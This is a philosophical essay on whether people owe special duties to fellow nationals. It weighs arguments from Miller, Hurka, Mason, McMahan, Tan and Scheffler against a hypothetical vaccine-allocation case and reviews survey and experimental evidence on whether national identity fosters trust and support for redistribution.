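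Davis offers a way to defend duties between strangers without claiming that they are close. A member of a large trade union may owe a fellow member support in a strike, but she does not have to help him refinance his mortgage. Her duty can be strong even though it covers only what the union exists to do. A father's duties to his son have no such limit and extend to the boy's health, education and happiness wherever he is.

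Davis thinks duties to fellow nationals are like those of union members, and tests this with an imagined plane crash. Survivors of many nationalities are stranded on a remote island, and one of them is able to share out food. It seems wrong for him to favor a woman merely because she comes from his country. A small ship then arrives with room for only some of the survivors. If it belongs to one country's navy, many people would accept that the crew should rescue that country's nationals. But if it is a fishing boat whose crew happens to come from that country, the crew should take the people in greatest need.

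On this view, the stranded man's lack of a special duty does not prove that fellow nationals never have one. But the navy belongs to a state, and Davis understands a nation as a kind of political community. The crew of a British warship would have the same reason to rescue a Scottish nationalist, an Englishman who thinks of himself only as English, and a British citizen who identifies with neither nation. The example supports duties between fellow citizens at least as well as duties between fellow nationals.

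### Loyalty and self-deception

Simon Keller argues in *Patriotism as Bad Faith* (2005) that patriotic loyalty distorts a person's judgment. A daughter can be devoted to her mother and still admit that other people's mothers are kinder or cleverer. On Keller's account, a patriot believes that his country deserves his loyalty because of its good qualities, such as its freedom or fairness, and thinks he has judged these qualities on the evidence. But his loyalty makes him want to go on believing in them, so he interprets the evidence in his country's favor. He must also hide this from himself, because he could not keep the belief if he saw that he held it out of loyalty.

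Suppose a Dane takes pride in her country's honesty, and then reads that a Danish bank has been laundering money for years. She decides that the bank is an exception because it is Danish, though she would have drawn a conclusion about Greece if the bank had been Greek.

McMahan describes something similar, though he accuses only racists of self-deception. A culture shapes its members' characters and also teaches them which characters to admire, so it is hardly surprising if they admire their own. He quotes Schopenhauer's remark that "the cheapest form of pride is national pride", since someone with qualities of his own to be proud of would not need to take pride in those he shares with millions.

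The nationalist can reply that loyalty does not require a flattering opinion. McMahan himself thinks people may owe something to unremarkable parents, and also to a nation they consider worse than its neighbors, which they may have a duty to improve by borrowing from other cultures. Someone who cares for her country in this way may not be a patriot in Keller's sense, but then his objection does not apply to her. False beliefs about someone also do not cancel a duty to him, so a man who wrongly thinks his brother is a genius should still visit him in the hospital.

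The objection is stronger against Miller's use of members' experience as evidence that their nation is valuable in itself. If loyalty produces the experience, people will have it whether or not the nation is valuable. Keller's argument means that evidence for the value of national membership should come from somewhere other than loyal members' feelings, though it does not show that membership lacks value.

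### A shared history of doing good

Thomas Hurka looks for this evidence in what people have done together. In *The justification of national partiality*, his 1997 essay in the same volume as McMahan's, he asks whether favoring fellow nationals is more like favoring one's family or favoring one's race. According to Davis, Hurka answers that partiality is appropriate between people who share a history of doing good or suffering evil. The reasons for it are stronger the more these people have interacted and the more good their relationship has produced.

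Two nurses who kept a clinic open together through ten years of epidemics have a reason to look after each other that they don't have to look after a newly arrived nurse, even if the newcomer is more skillful and better company. Two men who spent ten years running a protection racket together may be just as close, but what they did gives them no such reason. Hurka therefore need not accept Tamir's claim that gangsters have associative duties to one another.

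Hurka then compares families with a country like Canada. Family members are far closer to one another than Canadians in general are. But he thinks each Canadian benefits about as much from the rule of law and social programs such as medicare, the public health insurance system, as from her family. So a nation can provide a large amount of good even though its members are not close.

The strength of this case for national partiality depends on how the two scores combine. Suppose that, on scales from 0 to 10, a family scores 9 for closeness and 9 for good, and Canada scores 1 and 9. If the scores add up, the family gets 18 and Canada gets 10, so Canadians have more than half as much reason to favor one another as relatives do. If the scores multiply, the family gets 81 and Canada gets 9, so Canadians have only a ninth as much reason. Multiplying seems closer to what most people think, since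 benefiting from the same good courts does not make two people who have had nothing to do with each other almost like relatives.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the benefits Hurka describes are instrumental and do not show that membership is valuable in itself. Hurka's account can partly answer this, because the nurses' reason to care for each other comes from having run the clinic, not from the wages they earned there. But this answer works better for Canadians who helped to build or pay for medicare than for those who have only used it.

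Newcomers are also a problem for the view that shared history justifies favoring fellow nationals. A woman who became a Canadian last week has almost no history with other Canadians, and a baby born there last week has none, yet nobody thinks their claims are weaker than those of people with longer histories. Even within a family, shared history cannot be the only basis for partiality, because a newborn has a full claim on her parents before they have done anything together.

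Hurka's view also implies that people in a well-run country have more reason to favor one another than people whose government has never done much for them, unless those people have suffered a great deal together. McMahan rejects the similar claim that a nation with more admirable members has stronger reasons for partiality than other nations, although he thinks members who were conspicuously unworthy of allegiance might have none.

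Canada poses the greatest difficulty for a nationalist because it is a state in which many people in Quebec consider themselves a separate nation. French-speaking and English-speaking Canadians built Medicare and the courts together. If a Québécois has a reason to favor the people who share this history with him, that reason extends to a taxpayer in Alberta but not to a woman in Boston who was brought up to think of herself as Québécoise. Hurka's account can therefore support partiality among Canadians even if Canada is not a nation.

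### Citizens instead of fellow nationals

Andrew Mason accepts this consequence in *Special Obligations to Compatriots* (1997). He argues that citizenship is valuable in itself, and that nationality is not needed to explain what compatriots owe one another. Citizens belong to a body with great control over the conditions in which they live, far more than any of them has alone. They have equal status within it, which gives each of them recognition, and they can help make its laws and shape the culture behind them. Mason thinks this relationship is good partly because its members have special obligations to one another, including an obligation to give some priority to one another's needs.

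Mason's view differs from the view that citizens owe one another a fair return for what they receive. A man too disabled ever to pay taxes is still an equal citizen, so on Mason's view he has the same claim to priority as anyone else. Miller's argument that only nationality can take people beyond strict reciprocity therefore does not count against Mason's view. The Turkish welder in Copenhagen would also have a full claim on his neighbors as soon as he became a citizen, whether or not he felt Danish.

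A nationalist can still ask why these particular people should be citizens together. If Germany annexed Denmark on equal terms, Mason would need a reason other than the value of citizenship to object. This shows that nationality may matter in deciding where political boundaries should be, but not that it creates further duties once they are settled.

McMahan also accepts some special duties, including those of fair play, the reciprocity that participants in a common scheme owe one another. Most such schemes belong to the state, but McMahan thinks that fellow nationals also cooperate largely outside government, for example by keeping a language alive and passing on its songs and stories. The Danish woman in Buenos Aires might have duties of this kind if she ran a school that taught children Danish.

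Goodin shows why contributions are an awkward basis for membership. A society organized purely for mutual benefit would sooner admit guest workers as members than keep citizens who have been severely disabled since birth. Countries have often excluded guest workers from membership and kept their disabled citizens, and most people are glad of at least the latter.

McMahan's other source of duty is gratitude. A nation gives people the language they think in and much of what they value, so he considers them indebted to it roughly as children are to their parents. They should look after its culture and hand it on, which sometimes involves helping other members. But he says they owe this duty to the nation itself, and only indirectly to one another.

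It follows that gratitude gives an elderly Dane who goes without the flu vaccine no grounds to complain that her fellow nationals failed in a duty to her. She could say only that they had neglected the nation she belongs to, and that seems true only if the nation suffers when she does. Someone could fulfil a duty of gratitude to Danish culture by translating its poetry and do nothing for sick Danes. McMahan accepts that neither gratitude nor fair play creates associative duties, because neither comes from shared identity alone.

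Goodin goes further and denies that compatriots have any fundamentally special duties. On his lifeguard model, states only divide up the duties that everyone has toward everyone. Knight reports Miller's objection that nobody would divide the work as states do, leaving needy Swedes to Swedes with an average income of $24,000 and needy Somalis to Somalis with an average of $120. Goodin agrees that the division is bad and concludes that giving priority to compatriots is often wrong.

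### What other large groups could still claim

Some of these objections would rule out strong special duties in any large group, while others reject only the nation. The European Union helps tell the two kinds apart, because it has hundreds of millions of citizens, most of whom were born into it and will never meet, yet few people would call it a nation. A Dane might think she owes more to a Greek than to an equally poor Moroccan because the Greek is a fellow European.

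Knight would give her the same answer he gives to Swedes. The Moroccan is not responsible for being born outside the Union, so he should not be worse off because of it. Knight can accept that belonging to the Union is valuable to Europeans, but he thinks this value does not justify leaving outsiders with less. Goodin would allow her to favor the Greek only if dividing up the world's duties in this way served everyone. If either is right, membership in any other large group also creates no duties of its own.

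McMahan's argument about similarity would also count against her if she relied on European values, because some Europeans do not hold them and many Moroccans do. Values and membership would match more closely in a group that people join by choice, such as a church made up of converts. But its members would still be permitted, not required, to favor one another, because sharing a value is not enough to create a duty. Keller's objection would apply only if her loyalty depended on a flattering picture of Europe that she refused to examine. The comparison with racism would not apply if she could point to something Danes and Greeks have done together.

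The arguments of Hurka, Mason and McMahan could each support special duties between Danes and Greeks without a common nationality. If European cooperation has helped to prevent war between its members, Danes and Greeks share what Hurka looks for, a history of producing a very large good. Both can vote for the European Parliament, which gives them a form of the equal citizenship that Mason emphasizes, although the Union controls much less of their lives than their own states do. They also contribute to common programs and benefit from them, so McMahan's argument from fair play could apply. The resulting duties would presumably be weaker than those between two Danes, who do much more together.

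Miklós (2009) argues in *Nationalist Criticisms of Cosmopolitan Justice* that defenders of special duties to fellow nationals must do more than show that political communities produce goods valuable in themselves. They must also explain how those goods can override the claims of the people left out.

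## How much priority fellow nationals may be given

If fellow nationals owe one another something extra, that duty might be so weak that it only breaks ties. A government would then help its own citizen before a foreigner in equal danger. Or the duty might be strong enough to let the government save one citizen instead of several foreigners.

In a hypothetical version of the vaccine case, a government has 100 doses, each of which fully protects one person. Without the vaccine, 100 vulnerable people at home each have a 1 percent risk of dying, and 100 people abroad each have a 3 percent risk. The government would save one life on average by keeping the doses and three by sending them abroad, so keeping them would result in two more deaths on average.

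Miller describes priority for compatriots as giving some people's needs more weight than others'. A government that counts each life at home as two lives abroad should still send the doses abroad, because they would save three lives there for every one at home. To justify keeping them, it would need a weight above three, since the weight must always exceed the ratio between the two groups' risks. If the people abroad had a 30 percent risk, the weight would have to be above thirty. If both groups had the same risk, any weight above one would be enough.

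### How a duty can be stronger

People ordinarily think they have stronger duties to relatives and other associates than to strangers. In *Families, Nations, and Strangers*, Scheffler (1995) separates several things they may mean by this. They may mean that a woman must make greater sacrifices to help her brother than to help a stranger. They may also mean that if both need help and she can help only one, she may have to choose her brother, even if the stranger's need is more urgent. Some people also think she may harm a stranger, or violate his property rights, to get her brother something he badly needs, although she may not do this for another stranger. Scheffler notes that this last idea is more controversial.

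A government could favor its own people by raising taxes to buy them vaccine when it would not do so for foreigners. It could also keep the 100 doses it already has, or seize 100 doses that another country had paid for, when the ship carrying them stopped at one of its ports. Keeping and seizing have the same effect on who lives and who dies, so a government that counted each life at home as five abroad would find them equally justified. Most people would think seizing the doses much worse, so a single weight on the lives of fellow nationals cannot fully determine how much priority they may be given.

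### Miller's four duties

Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, avoids this result by dividing the duty to respect human rights into four duties of different force.

The strictest duty is not to violate people's rights oneself. It allows no partiality, so a government may not violate foreigners' basic rights even to secure large benefits for its own people. Seizing the shipment would presumably break this duty. Knight mentions another of Miller's examples, in which a country dumps its nuclear waste on foreign soil with no regard for the people there.

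Governments also have duties to provide people with the resources their rights require, such as food and medicine, and to protect them from others who would violate those rights. Miller lets a government give its own people's interests extra weight in both cases. The 100 doses are an example of such a resource. An example of protection is a navy that has one patrol ship when pirates threaten two sea routes. The navy may guard the route its own sailors use, even if somewhat more foreign sailors are threatened on the other.

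The weakest duty to foreigners is the duty to step in when those responsible for protecting their rights have failed. Suppose the rulers of a poor country spend its famine relief money on a palace. Miller thinks other countries have some duty to help the hungry, but that this duty generally comes after social justice at home. A rich country could then finish the clinics it owes to its own poorer regions before sending food abroad.

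This ranking is hard to defend to a starving child, whose need is the same whether a drought or a corrupt minister emptied the granary. It is easier to defend to the people who have to pay, since Danes, for example, might reasonably object to paying year after year for what a foreign minister has stolen. But the child did not steal anything, and Goodin would hold all states responsible for her.

Miller also recognizes duties to treat outsiders fairly in trade and in the use of the environment. Suppose a rich country could lower its tariff on sugar, which would be fairer to cane growers abroad but would close the beet factories in its own poorest region. Miller thinks that conflicts like this can be real dilemmas and that no simple rule determines which duty comes first.

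In the vaccine case, Miller would probably let the government keep the 100 doses. He allows it to give its own people extra weight when it provides resources, and it is not the body responsible for treating the people abroad. But Beaton and colleagues report his view that a government which favors its own people because of scarcity must also act on "background duties" that make it more likely that everyone's rights will be fulfilled in time. For example, it might help the other country produce its own vaccine, which could save people there next winter, but not the three who would die this winter.

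It is less clear how large a weight Miller would accept. In his original example, some of the foreigners are more vulnerable than some of the compatriots, but he doesn't say by how much. If the foreigners' risk were 30 percent, the government would be saving one person when it could have saved thirty. If Miller would still let it keep the doses, he is hardly weighing the two groups' interests at all. If he would not, he needs to say roughly where the limit lies. Brock (2008), in *What do we owe others as a matter of global justice*, similarly complains that Miller leaves it unclear how strong positive duties to foreigners are compared with those to fellow nationals.

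A limit can be estimated by comparing nations with families. Suppose a parent may count her child's life as ten strangers' lives, nine more than an impartial person would. In the illustration of Hurka's view, multiplying the scores for closeness and shared good gave Canadians a ninth as much reason to favor one another as relatives have. A ninth of the parent's extra nine is one, so each Canadian life would count as two foreign lives, and the doses would go abroad. To justify keeping them, the government would have to count each Canadian life as more than three foreign lives, which implies that a parent may count her child's life as more than nineteen strangers' lives. Some parents would accept that. But the numbers are invented, and the comparison shows only that a weight above three is large for people who have never met.

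### A second advantage for the rich

Scheffler's "distributive objection" is a complaint on behalf of the people a special duty leaves out. He imagines three people, A, B and C, who at first have no special ties. Suppose each has ten hours a week for helping the other two and divides them equally, so that everyone gives ten hours and receives ten. A and B then join a group whose members must put one another first. Each now gives the other eight hours and C two. C, who has not joined the group, still gives five hours to each of them.

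| Hours of help received each week | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before A and B join the group | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After they join | 13 | 13 | 4 |

A and B presumably enjoy belonging to their group, an advantage C lacks. Because they have this advantage, their duties to each other give them a second one. Scheffler adds that the complaint is stronger if A and B are also richer than C.

C still has a complaint if he forms a group of his own with other people of modest means and the other group is richer. The same is true of nations. Nearly everyone belongs to one, and liberal nationalists say that every nation may favor its own members, but some nations are much richer than others. Danes who favor Danes and Somalis who favor Somalis follow the same rule, but the Danes have far more to give one another. The objection would have had little force between Arden and Corra before the oil, when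 they were equally rich.

This objection would still apply if people chose their nations, unlike the complaint that birthplace is arbitrary. Someone's choice to join a rich group gives the poor no reason to accept less help from its members.

A defender of special duties can reply that friendship and other close relationships require a commitment to putting the other person first in some ways. These relationships are among the best things in human life, so morality must permit the commitments they require. Scheffler describes two answers open to the objector. First, the effects on outsiders, especially poor ones, may still limit which commitments are permissible. Second, the value of a relationship to the people in it may explain why they are allowed to favor each other, but not why they have to. The reply also applies poorly to nations, because it bases special duties on a commitment that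 each person makes, and most people are simply born into a nation.

Scheffler points out that if the objection works against nations, it also seems to work against families. Rich parents who pay for tutors and sailing lessons give more to children who already have more. Few people conclude that parents have no special duties to their children, so most people must think that special duties can survive the objection, at least in part. Scheffler does not endorse the objection. He thinks that equality and special ties both have authority in ordinary moral thought, and that people have not resolved the conflict between them. Seglow, in *Associative Duties and Global Justice*, accepts that fellow citizens have special duties and treats the objection as a problem those duties face in an unjust world.

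The objection matters for the vaccine case because the people at home may have a risk of only 1 percent thanks to good hospitals and uncrowded houses. If so, a government that keeps the doses gives more protection to people who are already safer because their country is rich.

### Justice before partiality

Miller weighs national duties against global ones. The philosopher Kok-Chor Tan instead holds, in a 2004 book that Knight quotes, that cosmopolitan justice sets "the limiting conditions" for patriotic commitments without denying that they matter. A mother may spend her wages on her children, but she may not spend the rent she owes her landlord on them, however much she loves them. In the same way, Tan thinks a nation may favor its members with whatever is justly its own. Once a nation has met the requirements of justice, he says, partial concern for compatriots "is not only to be expected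 but is unreasonable to deny".

The political theorist Charles Beitz also puts universal justice first. Rawls held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off, and Beitz would apply this principle to the whole world. A nation could then favor its members within fair global rules, but their special claims would not justify breaking those rules.

Tan would therefore begin by asking who should have had the 100 doses. If a just system would send vaccine wherever it prevents the most deaths, the doses belong abroad, and the government may not keep them even if it has reason to count each life at home as fifty abroad. But if it would give every country a share, and these doses are this country's share, the government may use them at home without showing that its people deserve a weight above three. Because the world is so unequal, Tan would probably doubt that a rich country's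 doses are simply its own to use.

Miller and Tan both hold that partiality toward fellow nationals may not override certain claims. For Miller, these include foreigners' claim that a government not violate their rights. Tan adds their claim to a just share of resources. How much partiality this allows depends on how much global justice demands. Knight, a luck egalitarian, would allow hardly any until the world was far more equal. Someone who thought global justice required only a decent minimum for everyone could accept Tan's order of priority and still let rich nations do a great deal for their own members.

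The philosopher Niko Kolodny doubts that special duties and general duties need to compete. As Knight describes the suggestion, a Swede who gives money to a fellow Swede instead of to Somalis also passes on part of her duty to help Somalis. Knight objects that the other Swede may not send any help, and that any help he does send will arrive late. With the vaccine, the suggestion fails completely, because nobody can pass on a dose after receiving it.

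### Keeping the doses in good faith

Tan also wrote *Crisis Nationalism* with Beaton and two others, so it is not independent support for his view, but it leaves governments somewhat more discretion than his own view does. They accept that a pandemic can create a real conflict between a country's own people and foreigners whose needs are just as basic. They think keeping scarce medicine at home becomes questionable if it denies other countries an equivalent opportunity to get some, worsens existing global injustice, or is possible only because of an unfair advantage. People cannot escape what they already owe to others by making a special arrangement among themselves.

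Suppose that the two countries in the vaccine case are equally rich, each bought 100 doses on the same terms, and a freezer failed in the country where people are at greater risk. Beaton and colleagues could accept the other government keeping its doses, provided that it had seriously considered the foreigners' needs and had not simply assumed that its own people came first. They would judge the government differently if it had used wealth gained through unfair trade rules to outbid a poor country. Keeping the doses would still result in two more deaths, but it would also add to an injustice from which the government already benefited.

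They also want a government that favors its own people to make up for it in other ways, for example by giving economic aid or lifting patent restrictions so that other countries can make the vaccine. Suppose the government keeps its 100 doses and pays for a later shipment that saves two people abroad. Together these save three people, as many as sending the 100 doses abroad would have saved. But sending those doses and also paying for the later shipment would save five. The later shipment is evidence that the government takes foreigners seriously, but it justifies keeping the 100 doses only if the government did not already owe foreigners both shipments.

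In 2020, the Trump administration tried to buy the world's available stock of remdesivir, an antiviral drug used against COVID-19. Beaton and colleagues consider this depriving other people of a basic good, which is worse than failing to help them. If they are right, Miller's duty not to violate rights applies, and no amount of extra weight given to Americans' interests could justify the purchase. They admit that the line between depriving people and failing to help them is hard to draw. Every buyer of a scarce drug leaves less for others, but a hospital that orders a week's supply has not violated anyone's rights.

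It is easier to object when a country holds far more vaccine than it can use. Beaton and colleagues discuss Canada, which was able to buy enough to vaccinate each of its citizens five times. Surplus doses save no lives at home, so a government could not justify keeping them by giving its citizens' lives more weight. A country might reasonably order extra before anyone knows which vaccines will work, but it loses that reason once it has enough of one that does.

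## Whether national identity makes people trust and share

Liberal nationalists have another argument, which does not depend on whether belonging to a nation is valuable in itself. Democracy and the welfare state work only if citizens trust one another, and liberal nationalists think a shared nationality is what leads millions of strangers to trust one another. Someone who agrees with McMahan that shared nationality creates no duties of its own could still accept this argument and value national identity for its effects.

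Mill applied the argument to democracy in 1861. He thought free institutions were next to impossible in a country of several nationalities, because people who read different newspapers and pamphlets never form the common public opinion that representative government needs. Miller extends the argument to redistribution.

### Paying if others pay

Føllesdal reconstructs Miller's reasoning by asking why people comply with a scheme that burdens them. Some pay their taxes whatever anyone else does. Free riders would rather not pay even if everybody else does, so they pay only if they fear punishment. Others are willing to pay their share only if they are convinced that other people are paying too.

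Suppose each Ardener owes a tax of 2,000 dollars a year to fund medical care for those who cannot afford it. If a quarter of Ardeners evade the tax, the rest must pay about 2,667 dollars each. Some of them decide this is too much and stop paying too. Once half the country evades the tax, the other half owes 4,000 dollars each. Many of the later evaders would have kept paying if they had trusted the others to keep paying, and a false rumor of evasion could have started the same collapse. Inspectors help, but they are expensive and cannot catch everyone. Miller thinks people who see one another as fellow nationals have the trust they need to prevent such a collapse, and that no other common identity is as well suited to producing that trust.

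This argument supports partiality only indirectly. It gives a government a reason to foster national feeling, and to favor fellow nationals only as far as that sustains it. In the vaccine case, a government that kept its 100 doses for this reason would have to show that sending them abroad would damage trust at home badly enough to outweigh two extra deaths. A single shipment probably wouldn't do that much damage, though voters might stop paying for vaccine if their government always sent it to other countries.

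Social scientists can test this argument, unlike the claim that nationality is valuable in itself. If it is right, people who identify more strongly with their nation should trust their fellow nationals more and be more willing to pay to support them. Reminding people of a nationality they share should also make them more generous to fellow nationals from other groups.

### Attachment, pride and belonging

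Miller and Ali (2013) reviewed the evidence for Miller's own argument in *Testing the national identity argument* and found that researchers had measured several different things as national identity. These included attachment (how close people feel to their nation), pride in the nation, and beliefs about what it takes to belong, such as respecting the laws or sharing the culture. Miller and Ali also distinguish patriots who criticize their country from those who do not.

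These attitudes need not go together. A woman may feel at home only in Denmark, be ashamed of what its governments have done, and think that anyone who settles there and obeys the law is as Danish as she is. Her neighbor may be very proud of Denmark and think that nobody can become Danish without adopting Danish customs. Miller and Ali report that measures of these attitudes are only weakly correlated and are related in different ways to support for social justice and the welfare state. They conclude from case studies of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom that the effect of national identity varies between societies, and that a society needs an identity both strong and inclusive.

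Studies of attachment to the nation have found little or no effect on support for the welfare state. *Do Shared Values Promote Social Cohesion?* (Breidahl, Holtug and Kongshøj 2018) summarizes several of them. In Canada, Johnston and colleagues found that people who felt closer to the nation were more supportive of only some parts of the welfare state. A British study found that support for the political community had no effect, and two American studies found that national identity had no significant effect on views about spending on health, education and welfare.

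In a cross-country study, Wright and Reeskens compared ethnic, cultural and civic ideas of who belongs to the nation. They found that only the ethnic idea was associated with more support for redistribution, while all three were associated with wanting to keep immigrants from sharing in welfare. This is awkward for liberal nationalists, who reject the ethnic idea. However, Breidahl and colleagues point out that the study measured each idea with a single question. For the cultural idea, the question was how important it is to speak the national language.

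### Proud people and equal incomes

The economist Moses Shayo expects national identity to reduce support for redistribution. His model, in *A Model of Social Identity with an Application to Political Economy* (2009), assumes that people care about both their own income and the status of the group they identify with. A low-income voter might identify with her class or her nation.

Suppose two thirds of a country's people earn $30,000 and the rest earn $60,000. The government taxes everyone at the same rate and divides the revenue equally, but taxation wastes some income, and the waste grows with the square of the tax rate.

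| Dollars per person | No tax | 25 percent tax |
|---|---|---|
| Lower earners | 30,000 | 31,250 |
| Higher earners | 60,000 | 53,750 |
| National average | 40,000 | 38,750 |

A lower earner who thinks only of her own income would choose a rate of 25 percent. If she identifies with her class, she also wants to narrow the gap between her class and the rich, so she votes for a higher rate. If she identifies with the nation, she wants it to do well compared with other nations, and because the tax has cost it 1,250 dollars per person, she votes for a lower rate. She is willing to give up some of her own income, as Miller would hope, but for the nation's standing rather than for its poorer members.

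Shayo tested this with 30 national surveys, most of them from the 1990s. People said how proud they were of their nationality and placed themselves on a ten-point scale from wanting larger income differences as an incentive to wanting more equal incomes. In 26 surveys, very proud people wanted less equality than people who were not proud, after Shayo controlled for income, schooling, age and sex. The difference was about 0.6 points in Britain and 2.1 points in the United States in 1990. In most Western democracies, moving from not proud to very proud was associated with as large a change in attitude as multiplying household income by 1.5 to 3. The pattern was much less clear in poorer countries.

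These results count against the idea that national pride makes people want equal incomes, but Miller's theory does not depend on that idea. A proud Dane could favor large differences in pay and still want free hospitals for everyone. Shayo notes that his question is about making incomes more equal, not securing a minimum standard of living for the poor. Breidahl and colleagues add that we cannot tell from people's pride what they are proud of. If the French are proud of their republican institutions, their pride may tell us more about the effects of republican values than about those of a national culture.

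### Comparing whole countries

Shayo also compared countries, measuring redistribution by how much taxes and benefits raised the poorest fifth's share of national income. Established democracies with more national pride redistributed less. West Germany had little pride and a lot of redistribution, while the United States had the reverse. Differences in national identity accounted statistically for 72 percent of the variation in redistribution in one set of surveys and 60 percent in another.

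These figures are less informative than they look. The 60 percent comes from 32 observations of only 14 countries, and hardly any of the relationship comes from changes within a country over time. Germans may have low national pride because of the Nazi period, and generous pensions because of a welfare system that Bismarck began, without either causing the other. The result also depends on the measure. When Shayo used social spending as a share of the economy instead, national identity accounted for about a quarter of the variation.

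Redistribution may also affect identity. In Shayo's model, a country that does little for its lower earners gives them less reason to take pride in their class, so more of them identify with the nation. Two countries with the same economy could then settle into different patterns, one with strong national identity and low taxes, the other with strong class identity and high taxes. Shayo therefore presents the comparison between countries only as a correlation, and relies on surveys of individuals to make it less likely that some outside factor explains both national identity and low redistribution. But those surveys are also correlational, and people who dislike high taxes may be prouder of their country for some other reason, such as a conservative upbringing.

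### What Danes think it takes to belong

Breidahl and colleagues come closer to testing liberal nationalism as its defenders understand it. In late 2014 they surveyed 1,282 adults in Denmark and scored each person's agreement with four sets of values. Conservative nationalist values included the views that everyone in Denmark should follow Danish traditions and that schools should emphasize Christianity. Liberal nationalist values included the views that being part of Danish society takes a commitment to Danish culture and that citizens should know its history. Liberal citizenship values included voting, free speech and equal opportunity. Multiculturalist values included support for a mix of religions on an equal footing.

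The table gives some of the results, adjusted for age, education, gender and political ideology. A figure of 0.2 means that people one standard deviation higher on a set of values were 0.2 standard deviations higher in trust or solidarity. A standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average. An asterisk marks statistically significant results.

| | Trust in ethnic Danes | Trust in immigrants | Solidarity with the worse off | Solidarity with immigrants |
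|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative nationalism | 0.07 | −0.09* | −0.12* | −0.15* |
| Liberal nationalism | −0.02 | −0.13* | 0.05 | −0.17* |
| Liberal citizenship | 0.03 | 0.07* | −0.01 | 0.08* |
| Multiculturalism | 0.21* | 0.27* | 0.19* | 0.25* |

Nationalists trusted immigrants less, which is unsurprising because many of them may not have regarded immigrants as fellow nationals. But they also trusted ethnic Danes no more than other people did, which is more damaging for Miller. Liberal nationalists were also no more willing to pay higher taxes for the worse off. Holtug has long criticized Miller, but Miller commented on the survey before the results appeared.

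Many people scored high on both kinds of nationalism, so the researchers also looked separately at those who were liberal but not conservative nationalists. They trusted strangers and immigrants more than the conservative nationalists did, and showed more solidarity on every measure. The comparison suggests that the content of a national identity matters, as Miller and Ali believe. It does not show that liberal nationalists trust more than people who are not nationalists.

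The survey is a limited test of Miller's argument because it measured beliefs about who belongs, and a Dane can be deeply attached to Denmark without thinking that newcomers must commit to its culture. It also compared Danes only with one another. A woman who cares little about Danish culture may still trust strangers because she knows that most of them feel bound to one another. Some of her trust would then come from a national identity she does not share. Breidahl and colleagues accept that shared identities may have effects like this that their survey could not detect.

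Researchers asked Danes whether they believed that other Danes shared their values. If common identity produces trust, those who believed this should have been more trusting, but in general they were not. Conservative nationalists who believed it showed somewhat more solidarity with the worse off than those who did not, but the difference was too small to make up for conservative nationalists' lower solidarity overall. Because 89 percent of Danes thought others shared their values at least to some degree, there were few people who disagreed to compare them with.

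### Which loyalty the nation replaces

An experiment can avoid some of these problems, because the researchers decide who is prompted to think about the nation. In *The Ties That Bind*, Charnysh, Lucas and Singh (2015) prompted Hindus in a survey to think of themselves as Indian, then gave them the chance to donate money to Muslims. The prompt increased donations. The effect depended on caste, and the researchers suggest that national identity changes the behavior of low-status Hindus more because it offers them a standing that their caste does not.

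Shayo gives much the same explanation for why lower earners identify with the nation. Using surveys, he found that people with higher incomes had a weaker national identity in all 22 democracies he studied. But national identity increased sharing in the Indian experiment, while in Shayo's surveys it appears to reduce support for sharing. These results are compatible if the effect of thinking as a national depends on how people would otherwise think of themselves. For example, a Hindu who thinks of herself as Indian instead of Hindu now shares a group with Muslims, and a factory worker who thinks of himself as American instead of working class now shares one with millionaires.

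Catalonia could provide a test, because it is a rich region whose taxes help support poorer ones. Shayo suggests that a Catalan who comes to think of herself as Spanish might want more redistribution. In a 1990 survey, pride in Spain was associated with more support for redistribution among 380 people in Catalonia, but with less support in the rest of Spain. The association in Catalonia was weak in a smaller sample from 1996, so the evidence is inconclusive.

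Being willing to give is also different from being willing to pay taxes. An article in the journal Starting Points describes a 2002 survey of 1,254 American citizens. As its author expected, people who identified strongly with the American people were readier to help others voluntarily than to support government help. One suggested reason is that Americans tend to assume welfare programs mainly help African Americans, whom many of them see as marginal members of the nation. The Indian experiment measured donations, so it does not show that the same Hindus would have voted for a tax to help poor Muslims. It also does not show how long the effect of a reminder lasts.

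### Trust without a common nation

Even if national identity produces trust, something else might produce it too. Føllesdal thinks the people who pay for a welfare state may need to share only a commitment to its institutions and an understanding of why those institutions are just. Agreeing on rules would not be enough, because rules need interpreting, and people become suspicious when they cannot see why others comply. But an Ardener can know that his neighbor accepts that the sick should get care, and know her reasons, without sharing her music or her view of Arden's history. Jürgen Habermas similarly thinks, according to an LSE blog post, that allegiance to founding documents, political principles and laws can hold a community together and sustain redistribution.

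The Danish results give this view only modest support. People who valued liberal citizenship trusted immigrants a little more, but they were no more willing than others to pay for the worse off. Answers to the statements in this index were also less consistent with one another than those in the other three indexes, so it may have measured liberal values poorly. Multicultural values were much more clearly associated with trust and solidarity, including trust in ethnic Danes. But trust may lead to multicultural values rather than result from them, since people who already trust others may find a mix of religions less threatening.

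Asking people about their values also tests Føllesdal's proposal only indirectly, because the proposal depends on whether people can rely on one another to comply with the institutions they share. In *Unpacking the Trust Mechanism Within Liberal Nationalism*, Zhan argues that national pride affects support for income equality mainly through trust in political institutions, and much less through trust in other people. Miller's explanation relies instead on trust between fellow nationals. If Zhan is right, a government could also earn the same trust in other ways, such as by collecting taxes honestly and paying benefits on time to Danes and Turkish welders alike.

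## Whether humanity has a shared identity of the required kind

Hardly anyone denies that a Dane should help a starving Peruvian if she easily can. The usual reason is that starving is terrible, which is true for any creature that can suffer. If humanity were an ethical community, the Dane would have a further reason to help because the Peruvian is a fellow human being, just as Miller thinks she has a further reason to help another Dane.

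Miller's account of nations provides a test for whether humanity has the required kind of shared identity. In his account, a nation's members are committed to one another and share a history and a distinct public culture. They also have a homeland and can act as a group, but these are matters of government. Membership creates duties only if it is also valuable in itself.

### Whether people think of humanity as "we"

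The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solidarity in Social and Political Philosophy* (2023) quotes a definition of a social group by the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner. Members of such a group see themselves as belonging to the same category, have some emotional involvement in it, and agree to some degree about what the group and their membership in it are worth. People waiting at a bus stop have something in common, but they are not a group in this sense. Everyone belongs to the human species, but humanity is a social group in this sense only if people care about belonging to it.

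Hamer, Penczek and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond WEIRD societies* that most people in all of the 58 countries in the World Values Survey except Morocco, Russia and Egypt said they saw themselves as world citizens. But this is easy to say, and someone who says it can still care far more about her own country.

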